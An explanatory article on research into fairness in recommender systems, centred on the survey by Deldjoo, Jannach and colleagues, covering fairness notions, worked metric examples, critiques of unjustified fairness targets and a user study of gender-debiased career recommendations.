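# Fairness in recommender systems: the 2023 survey by Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues

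## What did the survey examine, and what does it mean by fairness?

A recommender system is software that picks and ranks items, such as films, products, jobs or news stories, for each user. It usually works from records of what a person clicked, bought or played, and what people with similar records went on to choose. Streaming services, online shops, job sites and social networks all use recommender systems. Most people look only at the first few suggestions, so the order of a list influences what they watch, buy or apply for. Since the mid-2010s, a growing number of computer scientists have studied whether recommenders treat people fairly.

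Yashar Deldjoo, Dietmar Jannach, Alejandro Bellogín, Alessandro Difonzo and Dario Zanzonelli surveyed that research in *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022). They examined which kinds of unfairness researchers considered, what data they used and how they measured success. They concluded that most of the papers optimise an abstract measure of fairness and seldom explain why a given recommendation would be unfair, or to whom.

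### Whom a recommender affects

Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues examine recommender systems. They leave out systems like the standard example of an unfair algorithm, software that predicts whether a convicted person will offend again and whose predictions depend on ethnicity. They think recommenders only seem harmless at first, because a shop or a streaming service is a private business that can presumably suggest what it likes, and because nobody suffers much from a bad film tip. They give several cases in which many people would call a recommender unfair.

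A job site might harm its users by mainly recommending lower-paid jobs to certain demographic groups. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model trained on past data picks up whatever discrimination the data contain.

On a music service, the harm can fall on providers, the people or organisations behind the recommended items, who here are artists and their labels. The platform itself is not a provider in this sense and has its own interests. A platform that wants to keep its whole audience listening will tend to promote artists who are already popular. The extra exposure brings those artists more plays, which makes them look like even safer recommendations, and lesser-known musicians become less and less likely to reach listeners.

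Another example is a shop that promotes its most profitable goods, whether or not they are useful to the customer. The authors add that the shop may do nothing wrong by seeking profit, and that the wrong may lie in letting customers believe the suggestions reflect their own needs. In that case, "deceptive" may be a better word than "unfair".

Society at large can also have a stake, most obviously on news sites and social media, where a recommender might promote only one side of a political dispute or spread misinformation about a minority. These interests do not always conflict. Customers who get useful suggestions may come to trust the shop, and listeners who discover niche music may use the service more. But a single list cannot put everyone's preferred item at the top, so we can only judge whether a recommender is fair once we specify whom it should be fair to.

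### The authors and the paper

Jannach, a professor at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, is a central figure in recommender research. The university page *Dietmar Jannach* lists him as editor-in-chief of *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*, a steering committee member of the field's main conference since 2011, and an editorial board member of *User Modeling and User-Adapted Interaction*, which published the survey.

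Two of the survey's co-authors, Deldjoo and Bellogín, had earlier helped propose a fairness metric of the kind that the survey questions. *Recommender Systems Fairness Evaluation via Generalized Cross Entropy* (Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues, 2019) introduced the metric, a number computed from recommendations to show how fair they are. It measures the distance between how a system distributes its benefits and a "fair distribution" that the designer supplies. In the paper's toy example, a site serves its paying users better than its free ones. If the designer decides that both groups deserve equal service, the site scores 0.08, where zero means perfectly fair. If the designer decides that paying users deserve two thirds of the benefit, the same recommendations score 0.0025, which is close to perfect. The 2019 team presented this flexibility as a strength, but in the survey Deldjoo, Jannach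 and colleagues worry about how anyone is to know the right distribution.

In *CPFair*, Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo (2022) built an algorithm that reorders recommendation lists to narrow two gaps: active users get more accurate recommendations than inactive ones, and popular items get more exposure than those in the long tail, the many items that few users have interacted with. In tests on eight datasets, it narrowed both without lowering overall quality. In the survey, Deldjoo and coauthors call the argument that the gap between active and inactive users is unfair "not easy to follow". Deldjoo's doubts seem to predate the survey, since *CPFair* already states in its introduction that building algorithms to satisfy one specific criterion may be an oversimplified approach.

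Citations of the survey can differ in title and year because it has appeared in several versions. *A Survey of Research on Fair Recommender Systems*, the first version, appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 23 May 2022. The journal published the finished article online on 24 April 2023 and assigned it to an issue dated March 2024, so the survey is also cited as Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2024), *Fairness in recommender systems*.

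### How the authors chose what to count

Other surveys of the subject came out around the same time. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) is a book-length introduction that covers search engines as well as recommenders and classifies the possible problems by whom the system should be fair to, in what respect and over what period. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reviews over 60 papers from leading conferences and journals and classifies their definitions and methods. Both are useful for learning what a researcher could do about fairness. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues focused more on tallying what researchers had done. They recorded each paper's application, the sort of fairness it pursued, what it contributed and how it tested that contribution, then counted the papers in each category.

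To find the papers they searched DBLP, an online bibliography of computer science, for keywords in titles. They added papers from reference lists and others that they already knew about, and removed preprints and earlier surveys. In all they scanned 268 papers and kept 157, and at least two researchers read each one. (The abstract has "more than 160" and the introduction "more than 150". Only the second fits, though nothing much hangs on it.)

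Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues do not call their survey a strict systematic review, in which another team following the same fixed protocol would find the same papers. That seems right, if only because another team would know about different papers.

A search of titles can miss relevant papers that don't use the expected words, and plenty of relevant work predates that vocabulary. Ekstrand and colleagues trace concerns about exposure back to a 2002 metric for how far a search engine departs from an ideal presentation of content, and to a 2008 study of "retrievability", which examined how unevenly search systems make documents findable. They also count earlier research on popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular, as work on a type of fairness problem. A paper on any of these topics could easily have a title without "fair". Following up reference lists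 will have found some of these papers, but it is hard to know how many.

A title search can also include too much. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues suspect that some researchers have relabelled older work on the diversity of recommendations as fairness research, which the search will pick up. Part of any growth in the number of papers could therefore come from wider use of the word "fairness". This matters less for the survey's main purpose, which was to examine how people who say they study fairness go about it, because most of them put the word in the title.

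### Notions of fairness

In their survey, Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues set out six pairs of notions of fairness from the literature, without settling on a definition. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have argued about fairness for centuries. The survey illustrates the pairs with complaints that a user of a job site might make, and warns that the pairs overlap and the list is incomplete.

Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar individuals similarly. For example, two candidates with similar qualifications should rank about equally in a recruiter's list. The main difficulty is defining "similar", such as deciding whether a five-year career break makes two candidates different. Group fairness requires comparable treatment of whole groups on average, typically a majority and a group that shares a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such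 as gender or ethnicity, that should not put anyone at a disadvantage. Group fairness needs only group labels, which is probably why researchers use it more. But averages can hide unfair treatment of individuals. Women and men on a site may see equally well-paid jobs on average even if one woman sees far worse jobs than a man with the same CV, as long as another woman sees better ones.

Process fairness depends on the data a system uses and the rule by which it decides. A job site's process is unfair if it shows an engineering vacancy to a man but withholds it from a woman with the same record purely because of her gender. Outcome fairness depends only on who ends up with the good vacancies, so a site can fail on outcomes even if its software has no data on anyone's gender.

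Direct discrimination works through the protected attribute itself, while indirect discrimination works through something connected to it. In a segregated city, for example, one can often guess a candidate's race from their address. Deleting the sensitive column from the data, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", therefore doesn't rule out indirect discrimination. It can even make other data harder to interpret. A candidate's grades may partly reflect their family's social and economic position, and some researchers argue that a system has to take protected attributes into account to interpret such data properly.

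*Statistical and predictive parity.* These come from the study of yes-or-no predictions, and they have exact definitions. Let R = 1 mean that the site recommends a certain vacancy to a candidate, and Y = 1 that the candidate is in fact suitable. Statistical parity holds if the site recommends the vacancy to both groups at the same rate, regardless of suitability:

P(R = 1 | women) = P(R = 1 | men)

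Predictive parity holds if the site's recommendations are right equally often in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | R = 1, women) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1, men)

Suppose a site has 100 women and 100 men, and for historical reasons 20 of the women and 40 of the men have the experience a job requires. A perfectly accurate system recommends the job to exactly those 60 people. It satisfies predictive parity, because every recommendation is right, but fails statistical parity, because it reaches 20% of the women and 40% of the men. The site could equalise the rates by also recommending the job to 20 women who lack the experience, but then only half of its recommendations to women would be right, violating predictive parity. Hiding the job from 20 qualified men would satisfy both criteria, but it is not clear that this would be desirable.

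Fairness can be treated as static or dynamic. A static measure assesses fairness at one point in time, with fixed users, vacancies and lists. Dynamic notions allow for new users, new items and groups whose make-up changes. The difference can be large because recommenders learn from behaviour they influence. If few women see engineering vacancies this month, few will apply, and a system that learns from applications may show women even fewer next month.

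Fairness notions can be associative or causal. Anyone with a job site's records can compute an associative measure and find, for example, that women saw engineering vacancies half as often as men. A causal notion involves a counterfactual, such as whether a particular woman would have seen the vacancy if she had been a man. To answer that, a researcher needs both the records and a model of how gender affects education, work history and clicking habits, and the accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the model.

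### Why the authors want normative claims

None of these definitions comes with a reason for adopting it. Justifying one requires a normative claim, which here is a statement of what a recommender ought to provide, to whom and why. "Women saw half as many engineering vacancies as men" only describes a site. Judging that difference unfair requires a normative claim such as "Equally qualified people ought to see the same vacancies, because access to work should not depend on gender." Ekstrand and colleagues use "bias" for the fact and "fairness" for the moral, legal or ethical judgement. They point out that some biases have no bearing on fairness, and that designers introduce others on purpose to correct an unfair result.

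The same distribution can look fair or unfair depending on the grounds for claiming a share. Ekstrand and colleagues take four such grounds from the literature on distributive welfare: prior rights, such as a contract; compensation for those who face higher costs; reward for those who contribute more; and fitness, which means giving goods to whoever can make best use of them. On a music service, for example, a handful of stars might get most of the exposure. Reward might justify this if the stars bring in the subscribers, and fitness might justify it if listeners enjoy them most. Compensation would favor giving unknown artists more exposure if they are unknown mainly because no one promoted them. Designers who use a metric that checks for equal exposure are taking a side in this dispute, even if they don't realize it.

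The survey's request that researchers say which side they are on has a precedent in Cooper's *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020), which the survey cites. Cooper points out that computer scientists state their mathematical assumptions when they prove something about an algorithm, because the proof is worthless where those assumptions fail, but they rarely state their moral assumptions. Cooper's example is a paper on classification in which researchers proved that a system could become fairer to a disadvantaged group, with no loss of accuracy, by collecting more data about that group alone. Cooper accepts the mathematics but objects to the unstated premise that collecting data is harmless. In the United States the groups in question have a long history of being surveilled, so the remedy would have put a new burden on the people it was meant to help.

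Cooper recommends that researchers write such premises down, with help from social scientists if necessary, and then vary them to see whether the conclusion still holds, much as they would test a mathematical result. For example, the amount of extra surveillance that is tolerable in exchange for a fairer score might be none for mortgages and a little in healthcare. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) also argues that writing assumptions down lets other people review them as strictly as they review the mathematics.

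Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues could find neither a clear normative claim nor any indication of who was making one in most of the papers they read. They give the example of niche films, which many researchers think recommenders unfairly neglect, though the papers offer little evidence that anyone outside computer science is arguing about this. People do argue publicly about discrimination at work, so a researcher who builds a fairer job site can point to that debate to show whose complaint the algorithm is supposed to address.

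## How do researchers study and measure fairness in recommendations?

A typical paper on fair recommendation proposes an algorithm, runs it on recorded data and reports a fairness metric. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues found this pattern across the 157 papers they reviewed in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*. The earliest of these papers dates from 2017, partly because the survey left out older work that doesn't mention fairness, and the number of papers per year has grown since.

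### What the papers have in common

Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues class a paper as technical if it proposes an algorithm or a metric or analyses data, and as conceptual if it mainly discusses what fair recommendation involves. Most of the papers they surveyed are technical, and most of those propose algorithms. Deldjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because they surveyed computer science.

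More papers deal with group fairness than with individual fairness, and few deal with both. A large majority consider fairness to only one side, such as users or providers, and these two get about equal attention. Sixteen of the 157 papers treat fairness as dynamic, and only three take a causal approach. One of those three uses counterfactuals to explain recommendations in finance.

Films and music are by far the most common subject, followed by e-commerce and finance, and only a few papers deal with jobs. More than a third of the papers use one of the MovieLens datasets of film ratings. Some of these datasets contain no protected attributes, so researchers can't use them to test whether a recommender serves women worse than men.

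Researchers often derive groups from behaviour, dividing users into active and inactive ones, or films into popular and long-tail ones, usually at a threshold they pick themselves. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues found nobody who had checked how reliable such groupings are.

The survey also classifies 83 technical papers by type of experiment. Most used offline experiments, which rely on recorded data rather than live users. Six involved human participants, and three reported field tests, in which a company tries different versions of a system on its customers. One paper in the whole survey relied on interviews.

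In an offline experiment, a researcher hides part of each user's record, trains a recommender on the rest and checks whether it recommends the hidden items. In a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) points out that this costs far less than recruiting participants or running a live test. Researchers can quickly compare many algorithms on several datasets and discard the bad ones. But the records are incomplete, so if someone would have loved a film but never came across it, the test counts that recommendation as a miss.

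Most of the technical papers came without code or data, which makes their results hard to check. Even so, Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues think sharing is more common in this field than in AI research generally.

### Where an algorithm can intervene

An algorithm can make recommendations fairer by changing the data before training, the model during training, or the finished list.

Pre-processing means changing the training data. If most of a job site's records come from men, a model trained on them will mainly learn what men click on. A researcher can draw equal numbers of records from women and men, or add artificial records, and then train the model as usual.

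In-processing alters the training itself. A recommender normally learns by reducing a number, the loss, that measures its prediction errors. The researcher adds a penalty for unfairness:

loss = prediction error + λ × unfairness

Here λ (lambda) is a weight that the researcher chooses. At λ = 0 the model trains for accuracy alone, and a larger λ usually makes the recommendations fairer but leads to more errors.

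Post-processing reorders the model's list of recommendations without changing the data or the model, so researchers also call it re-ranking. Suppose a music service predicts a listener's interest in a star's song at 0.82 and in an unknown singer's song at 0.80. If the service adds 0.05 to the score of every long-tail song, the unknown singer's song moves ahead, and the listener probably loses very little. Naghiaei and colleagues' *CPFair* is a re-ranking method. LinkedIn also used re-ranking in one of the three field tests, giving a random half of the recruiters on its Recruiter service lists adjusted for gender representation.

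Comparatively few researchers change the data. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues suggest that in-processing and re-ranking are more common because they are easier to apply to existing systems. This explanation is plausible for re-ranking, which often needs only the recommendation list, the predicted scores and the group labels, but it seems less convincing for in-processing, which requires retraining the model.

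### Four fairness metrics

In-processing and re-ranking both need a fairness metric to optimize. Researchers have used over 30, according to *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025). Most of them measure how some benefit is divided. For providers the benefit is usually exposure, and for users it is usually effectiveness, meaning how well the recommendations match what they want.

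The simplest of the common metrics is the share of long-tail items in a list, averaged over all users:

long-tail share = long-tail items in the list ÷ all items in the list

If two of ten recommended films belong to the long tail, the share is 0.2. The result depends on where the researcher draws the line between popular and long-tail films. The formula also doesn't determine whether 0.2 is enough.

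The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures income inequality. Here it measures how unequally items share exposure. Sort the n items in a catalogue from least to most exposed, and let Eⱼ be the exposure of item number j, for example the number of lists in which it appears. Then

Gini = Σⱼ (2j − n − 1) × Eⱼ ÷ (n × Σⱼ Eⱼ)

where Σⱼ means adding up over all items. The less exposed half of the catalogue gets negative weights and the more exposed half gets positive ones, so if all items have equal exposure the terms cancel and the index is 0. Suppose four songs appear 0, 10, 20 and 70 times. Their weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the top of the fraction is 0 − 10 + 20 + 210 = 220. The bottom is 4 × 100 = 400, and the index is 0.55. It makes no difference to the index which songs get the exposure. A service that always recommended the same few obscure songs would score as badly as one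 that always recommended the same few hits.

For users, the most straightforward metric is the difference in average recommendation quality between two groups:

difference = | average quality for group A − average quality for group B |

Quality can be any measure of effectiveness. A common choice is NDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the items a user wants appear near the top of the list.

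The worst-off measure instead tracks those who do badly:

worst-off score = average quality for the t% with the lowest quality

The researcher chooses t and looks for the system with the highest score, which is why this approach is also known as max-min fairness. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. One version, for newly added items, calculates the proportion of interested users who are recommended each item, then averages the proportions for the items that do worst.

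These last two metrics can rank systems differently on fairness. Suppose system X gives group A an average quality of 0.40 and group B 0.30, while system Y gives both groups 0.25. Both groups are better off under X, but the difference between them is 0.10 under X and zero under Y, so Y looks fairer by that measure. X looks fairer when measured by the quality the worst-off group gets, which is 0.30 under X and 0.25 under Y.

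### How the target distribution decides the verdict

Many metrics, like the one Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues proposed in 2019, compare what a group receives with a target distribution, the division that counts as fair. In an invented example, a music service has two groups of artists, A and B. Group B supplies 20% of the songs in the catalogue and receives 20% of the exposure, but accounts for 35% of the songs that users would like.

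| Target distribution | Fair share for B | Exposure B receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the catalogue | 20% | 20% | Fair |
| Equal shares for both groups | 50% | 20% | 30 points short |
| Share of the songs users would like (relevance) | 35% | 20% | 15 points short |

The recommendations are the same in every row. No single change could meet all three targets. For example, if the service raised group B's exposure to 35%, it would meet the relevance target, but B would be 15 points above its share of the catalogue and 15 points below an equal share.

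Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues identified these three as the main targets in the literature and equal shares as the most common. Catalogue shares and equal shares are easy to calculate once the groups are fixed. A relevance target requires an estimate of what users would like, which researchers usually get from the records of an existing service. If listeners have rarely come across group B's songs, the records may well understate how many of those songs they would enjoy, in which case the 35% would be too low.

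### Faults in the metrics themselves

Even when researchers agree on what to measure, the resulting score may not be meaningful. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023) examined eight metrics of how exposure is spread over individual items in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, and found at least one limitation in each metric.

Some of the formulas fail in ordinary use. Entropy, which is higher when exposure is more even, requires the logarithm of each item's share of exposure. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the original formula gives no score if any item is never recommended. This happened with all seven recommenders the team tested, on all six datasets.

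Another metric, the fraction of satisfied items, is the share of items that appear in users' recommendation lists at least a minimum number of times. The minimum is the total number of slots in all users' lists divided by the number of items, rounded down. If a service has 5,000 slots and 10,000 items, the minimum is zero, so every item meets it and the service gets a perfect score whatever it recommends.

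Other metrics can't reach the ends of their scales. Researchers usually describe the Gini index as running from 0 to 1, but in the four-song example it can't go above 0.75, even if one song gets all 100 appearances. This limit hardly matters in a catalogue of thousands, but it can in a field like insurance, where a company has few products to recommend.

The paper describes an artificial service with 1,000 users, 10,000 items and recommendation lists of ten. At the start, every user sees the same ten items and the other 9,990 never appear. Exposure could hardly be more unequal, yet two of the metrics, II-D and AI-D, are very close to zero, which is supposed to mean almost perfectly fair.

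Both metrics measure how far each item's exposure is from what it would get if the service recommended items at random. With 10,000 items, random selection would give each one very little exposure, so an item that gets none has only a tiny gap. Nearly all the items get none, so the average gap over the whole catalogue is small despite the large gaps for the other ten.

The team then replaced the repeated items step by step, until each of the 10,000 items appeared in exactly one list. II-D did not change, because it adds up the gaps for each user separately. Each user always has one item in first place, one in second place and so on, so changing which items fill those places leaves the total the same.

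The other metrics did respond, but very differently. When one item was still on every user's list and different items filled all the other places, Jain's index, another measure of evenness, was close to 0. Entropy, the fraction of satisfied items, and the share of the catalogue that appears were each about 0.9. On all four scales, 1 means perfectly fair.

A similar contradiction appeared in real data from the music service Last.fm. A recommender that suggests the most popular items showed only 27 of 2,823 items to 1,859 users. Its Gini index was 0.995, almost the worst possible, but its AI-D was 0.0007.

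AI-D is still somewhat useful for comparing recommenders, because it ranked them in much the same order as most of the other metrics did. But someone who sees a score of 0.0007 on its own could mistake it for evidence that the system is fair. Rampisela and colleagues repaired several of the metrics, mainly by rescaling them so that the ends of the scale correspond to the most and least equal recommendations a system could produce. They could not do this for II-D and AI-D, because nobody has found a general formula for their highest and lowest possible scores.

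### Groups, individuals and combined scores

A different problem arises when researchers treat a measure of fairness between groups as evidence about individuals. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) tested this by having four language models recommend films, jobs and music artists, then applying the same metrics to groups and to individual users.

The film test used MovieLens and divided 620 users into 12 groups by gender, age and whether they worked. One model, GLM-4-9B, was given only the films people had liked, not their personal characteristics. The Gini index of its recommendation quality was 0.130 between groups but 0.705 between individuals. So the groups did about equally well on average, while some people got far better recommendations than others.

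Some gap is unsurprising because averages tend to vary less than individual values, but this gap is very large. About 62% of the users received no film that matched the hidden part of their record. Some of the 0.705 probably comes from incomplete records rather than from bad recommendations.

Scores for individuals could not reliably replace scores for groups either, because no individual metric consistently ranked the systems in the same order as a group metric. However, the same system always scored as fairest on the Gini index for both individuals and groups. Fairness between groups also got worse as the team combined more characteristics to define them. A recommender can serve women and men about equally, and young and old about equally, and still serve older women badly. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues had noted that researchers largely overlooked such combinations.

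Researchers have also tried to combine fairness and relevance in a single number, since a service could achieve perfectly equal exposure by recommending items that nobody wants. *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (2024) examined how such metrics behave in practice. In *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) describe them as often unstable and often weighted toward one of the two aspects.

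Their alternative first finds the best combinations of fairness and relevance that the data allow. These form a curve, the Pareto frontier, along which any gain in one means a loss in the other. The researcher picks a point on the curve and measures how far each system is from it. In the paper's illustration, model A is the fairest, model B gives the most relevant recommendations and model C is a compromise. A scores higher than C when fairness and relevance are averaged, at 0.55 to 0.50, but C is closer to the middle of the frontier, at a distance of 0.376 to A's 0.582. Measuring distance avoids rewarding a system for being very good at one thing and poor at the other, but the researcher still has to decide how much weight to give fairness relative to relevance, and that choice can change which system ranks first.

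## Why might a good fairness score not show that a system is fair?

A system's score on a fairness metric can improve without anyone being treated more fairly, even if the metric has none of the mathematical faults that Rampisela and colleagues found. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues argue that this can happen with three common aims: recommending fewer popular items, giving active and inactive users equally good recommendations, and calibrating recommendations to each user's past choices. They also object that researchers rarely justify their target distributions. But they grant that each of the three aims can serve fairness in some circumstances.

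### Recommending fewer popular items

Many researchers count a recommender as fairer if it recommends more of the less popular items. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues object that some items are unpopular because they are bad. The usual metrics count less popular items regardless of quality, so a film service could improve its score by recommending worse films.

In *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024) reviewed 123 papers, 56 of which deal with fairness, and found that most simply assume a focus on popular items is a problem. They point out that newspaper bestseller lists also bring attention to books that already have plenty. That may be fine if the books sell because readers like them. Popular items are also sensible suggestions for new users, since the service knows nothing about them yet, and Netflix deliberately mixes some general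 popularity into its personalised rankings.

The few user studies that Klimashevskaia and colleagues found give this some support. Cremonesi and colleagues (2014) had 382 people use a simulated hotel-booking site. In low season, when every hotel had rooms, a plain list of the most popular hotels satisfied people most. In high season, when those hotels were full, a different algorithm did better. Lee and Lee (2015) tested a recommender that suggested less familiar musicians to 44 people, and the average relevance rating fell from 3.8 to 3.3 out of 5. But the 50 people in a 2012 study by Yin and colleagues gave high ratings to films from an algorithm designed to recommend less popular titles. These studies looked at whether users were satisfied, so they don't establish whether providers get a fair chance.

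The best reply to the objection is that relying on popularity can be unfair to providers, because popularity partly reflects earlier exposure and is therefore an unreliable guide to quality. Recommenders learn from choices that they influence, so one of two equally good songs could become much more popular just because it got a few more plays in its first week. The musician who lost out would have a reasonable complaint, and pointing to the low play count would not answer it.

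The strength of this effect varies. In a field test at a North American retailer, which Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe, Lee and Hosanagar found that a recommender increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular ones even more. The niche sellers sold more, but their share of sales fell. Whether that is unfair depends on whether they are owed a share of the market or only a chance to sell more. In simulations that Jannach and others published in 2015, some algorithms reinforced the concentration on popular items over time and others reduced it. Many researchers mention reinforcement as a reason for their work but often don't test for it.

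Klimashevskaia and colleagues also distinguish popularity bias that limits the value of recommendations from popularity bias that does harm. A shop that recommends what customers would have bought anyway wastes an opportunity. A music service may do harm if its focus on established stars keeps artists of an underrepresented gender from reaching listeners. A social network may also do harm if it spreads misinformation because controversial posts get many clicks.

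One proposed definition counts a focus on popular items as popularity bias only when it is strong enough to "limit the value of the system or create harm" for someone involved. Under an earlier definition, a system is biased if it recommends popular items more often than their popularity warrants. This is hard to apply. For example, if a service shows everyone the same top ten items, it is unclear whether that is more often than their popularity warrants.

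The new definition requires researchers to find out who is worse off. The drawback is that they can't calculate popularity bias from the recommendations alone. Popularity bias in this sense also isn't necessarily unfair, since a customer who gets obvious suggestions has received poor service but probably hasn't been wronged. Klimashevskaia and colleagues accept this, and say that reducing popularity bias serves fairness only when a normative claim supports it.

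### Equal quality for active and inactive users

Recommenders usually work better for people who use them a lot. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a shop has more data on someone who has bought 200 things than on someone who has bought three. Some people are inactive because they rarely need the service, and others don't want it to collect their data. It could even be unfair to close the gap by giving active users worse recommendations than the system can produce. Deldjoo and colleagues mention another option, changing the interface to get more information from inactive users.

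*CPFair*, by Naghiaei and colleagues, narrowed the gap in recommendation quality between active and inactive users without lowering overall quality, so closing the gap doesn't have to make a service worse overall. But average quality can stay the same while active users lose and inactive users gain, so this result does not rule out that the gap narrowed partly because active users got worse recommendations.

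A better reply, which Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues raise, is that some groups may have had fewer opportunities to use the system. Suppose a shopping app runs badly on cheap phones. People with those phones browse less, so the app has less data on them and recommends worse products. The company is then partly responsible for their inactivity, and these users have grounds for complaint. Another app could have the same gap in quality because its inactive users don't care for shopping. The metric would be identical for both apps, so a researcher has to find out why people are inactive to tell the two cases apart, which is rarely possible from purchase records alone.

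### Calibration

Calibration means matching the mix of recommended items to the mix in a user's past choices. If 70% of the films someone watched were dramas and 30% were documentaries, a calibrated list of ten has seven dramas and three documentaries. An algorithm that only picks the films the user is most likely to choose might fill all ten places with dramas.

Some researchers describe recommendations as fairer when they also cover a user's secondary interests. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues suspect that this is often just better personalisation. A service that neglects everyone's secondary interests equally is mediocre, but it doesn't seem unfair.

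Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues accept that calibration can matter for fairness if users with niche tastes are also marginalised in other ways, for instance because of their ethnicity or national origin. An algorithm that concentrates on mainstream items would serve these users badly, and an average over all users might hide this. Niche taste and marginalisation plausibly overlap among migrants who listen to music from their home country, but less plausibly among collectors of obscure progressive rock. With suitable data, researchers could check this by comparing how well calibrated the recommendations are for different groups. Abdollahpouri and colleagues made such comparisons in 2020, treating worse calibration for one group as a possible sign of unfairness.

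Calibration takes people's past choices as the standard. If a job site has mostly shown a woman low-paid vacancies, she will mostly have clicked on those, and calibrated recommendations will give her more of them. Calibration for users doesn't necessarily help providers either. Klimashevskaia and colleagues report that when some of them reproduced a calibration method in 2022, it matched each user's taste for popular items but did not necessarily do much about popularity bias across the platform. This makes sense because the method still recommends popular items to people who like them.

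### Targets that nobody has justified

Re-ranking can bring recommendations close to almost any target distribution, and Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues call the methods for this "almost trivial". Choosing the target is harder, but they found that researchers nearly always take it as given and offer little or no guidance on how to choose it. Sometimes even the groups are arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues (2021), for example, grouped accommodation by price range, which is not a legally protected characteristic. Experiments like this mainly show that an algorithm would work if somebody supplied the groups.

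One could defend such work by saying that choosing the target is someone else's job. The designer of a general method can't know the circumstances of every music service and job site, but a method that accepts any target is useful to people who know their own. If an employer with an affirmative action policy wants a certain proportion of recommendations to go to an underrepresented group, a re-ranker is the right tool. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues agree that general-purpose methods are desirable.

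This is a good defence of the algorithm, but concluding that the recommendations have become fairer also requires a normative claim.

The evidence behind this objection has limits too. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues looked at what researchers wrote, and a fairness target can be right even if nobody explained why. A researcher who equalises women's and men's access to job advertisements may have thought the reason too obvious to state. The survey also reports that most papers lack a clear normative claim, but it gives no exact count, although it counts many other things. It does not try to measure how many people receive unfair recommendations or how much harm these do.

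### The abstraction trap and the McNamara fallacy

Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues connect these problems to the "abstraction trap", an idea from Selbst and colleagues' 2019 work on fair machine learning. They say researchers fall into this trap when they simplify a social problem so much, in order to apply their usual tools, that their solution no longer works in the real setting. On a job site, researchers might leave out how recruiters read a ranked list and why some candidates have thin CVs, and keep only a list, two groups and a target. Computer scientists can't do without abstraction, as Deldjoo and colleagues acknowledge, so the difficulty is deciding which details are safe to drop.

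Jannach had already made a related criticism of his field. *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (Jannach and Bauer, 2020) argues that recommender researchers rely too heavily on whatever is easy to measure. The fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary who reputedly did the same during the Vietnam War. Of 117 recommender papers from two large AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, over 92% relied on offline experiments alone, as did almost three in four papers at the main conference on recommender systems.

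Jannach and Bauer mainly criticize the use of prediction accuracy to judge recommender systems. An algorithm can correctly predict that a customer wants a certain product, but if she was about to buy it anyway, the shop gains nothing and may miss the chance to show her something else. They also list a number of studies in which offline results were a poor guide to how well algorithms worked in practice. They discuss fairness only briefly, so applying their argument to fairness metrics extends it. Jannach has extended it this way himself, with different coauthors, in both the fairness survey and the popularity survey, so it seems safe to treat this as his own view.

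Some direct evidence supports the extension. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe two 2023 studies, by Ferwerda and colleagues and by Lesota and colleagues, that asked people how popular they thought their recommendations were. The answers often correlated poorly with the metrics.

The abstraction trap is a mistake in setting up the problem, while the McNamara fallacy is a mistake in checking the solution. A team can make one without the other. For example, a team could spend months with job seekers working out how a job site should treat them, then test its algorithm only on old click records. That team would still need a study with people. Another team could run a large live trial of a target that nobody has justified, and would still need a reason for choosing it.

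### Students who preferred the biased recommender

Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues cite two studies that did involve people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, built a system that suggests college majors based on what a person likes on Facebook. They trained it on data from 16,619 Facebook users, who had declared 1,380 different fields of study. (The raw data also included "Defense Against the Dark Arts".)

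The system represents each user's interests as a list of 100 numbers, p. To remove gender, the team calculated the average list for women and the average for men, and took the direction from one to the other, v, scaled to length 1. They then subtracted the part of each user's list that lies in that direction:

p′ = p − (p · v) v

Two users whose lists differ only in that direction become identical, so they get the same suggestions. For comparison, the team built a "gender-aware" system that used only women's data for women and only men's data for men.

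In offline tests, the debiased system scored better than the gender-aware system on both accuracy and fairness. Its NDCG for the top ten suggestions was 0.010, compared with 0.005. The unfairness score is the difference between women's and men's average predicted scores for a major, averaged over all majors. It was 1.1188 for the debiased system and 1.1445 for the gender-aware system.

The team then recruited 202 students at an American university, each of whom used one of the systems and received three suggestions. A suggestion scored 1 if the student would consider it as a future career, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for "no". The debiased system's suggestions averaged 0.279 and the gender-aware system's averaged 0.372, a statistically significant difference.

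Part of the explanation may be that students avoided majors they associated with the other gender. Average acceptance was 0.23 for these majors, 0.364 for majors students associated with their own gender, and 0.342 where the student perceived no dominant gender or the team could not classify the match. Few students openly endorsed gender stereotypes in career choice, though people tend to under-report such views.

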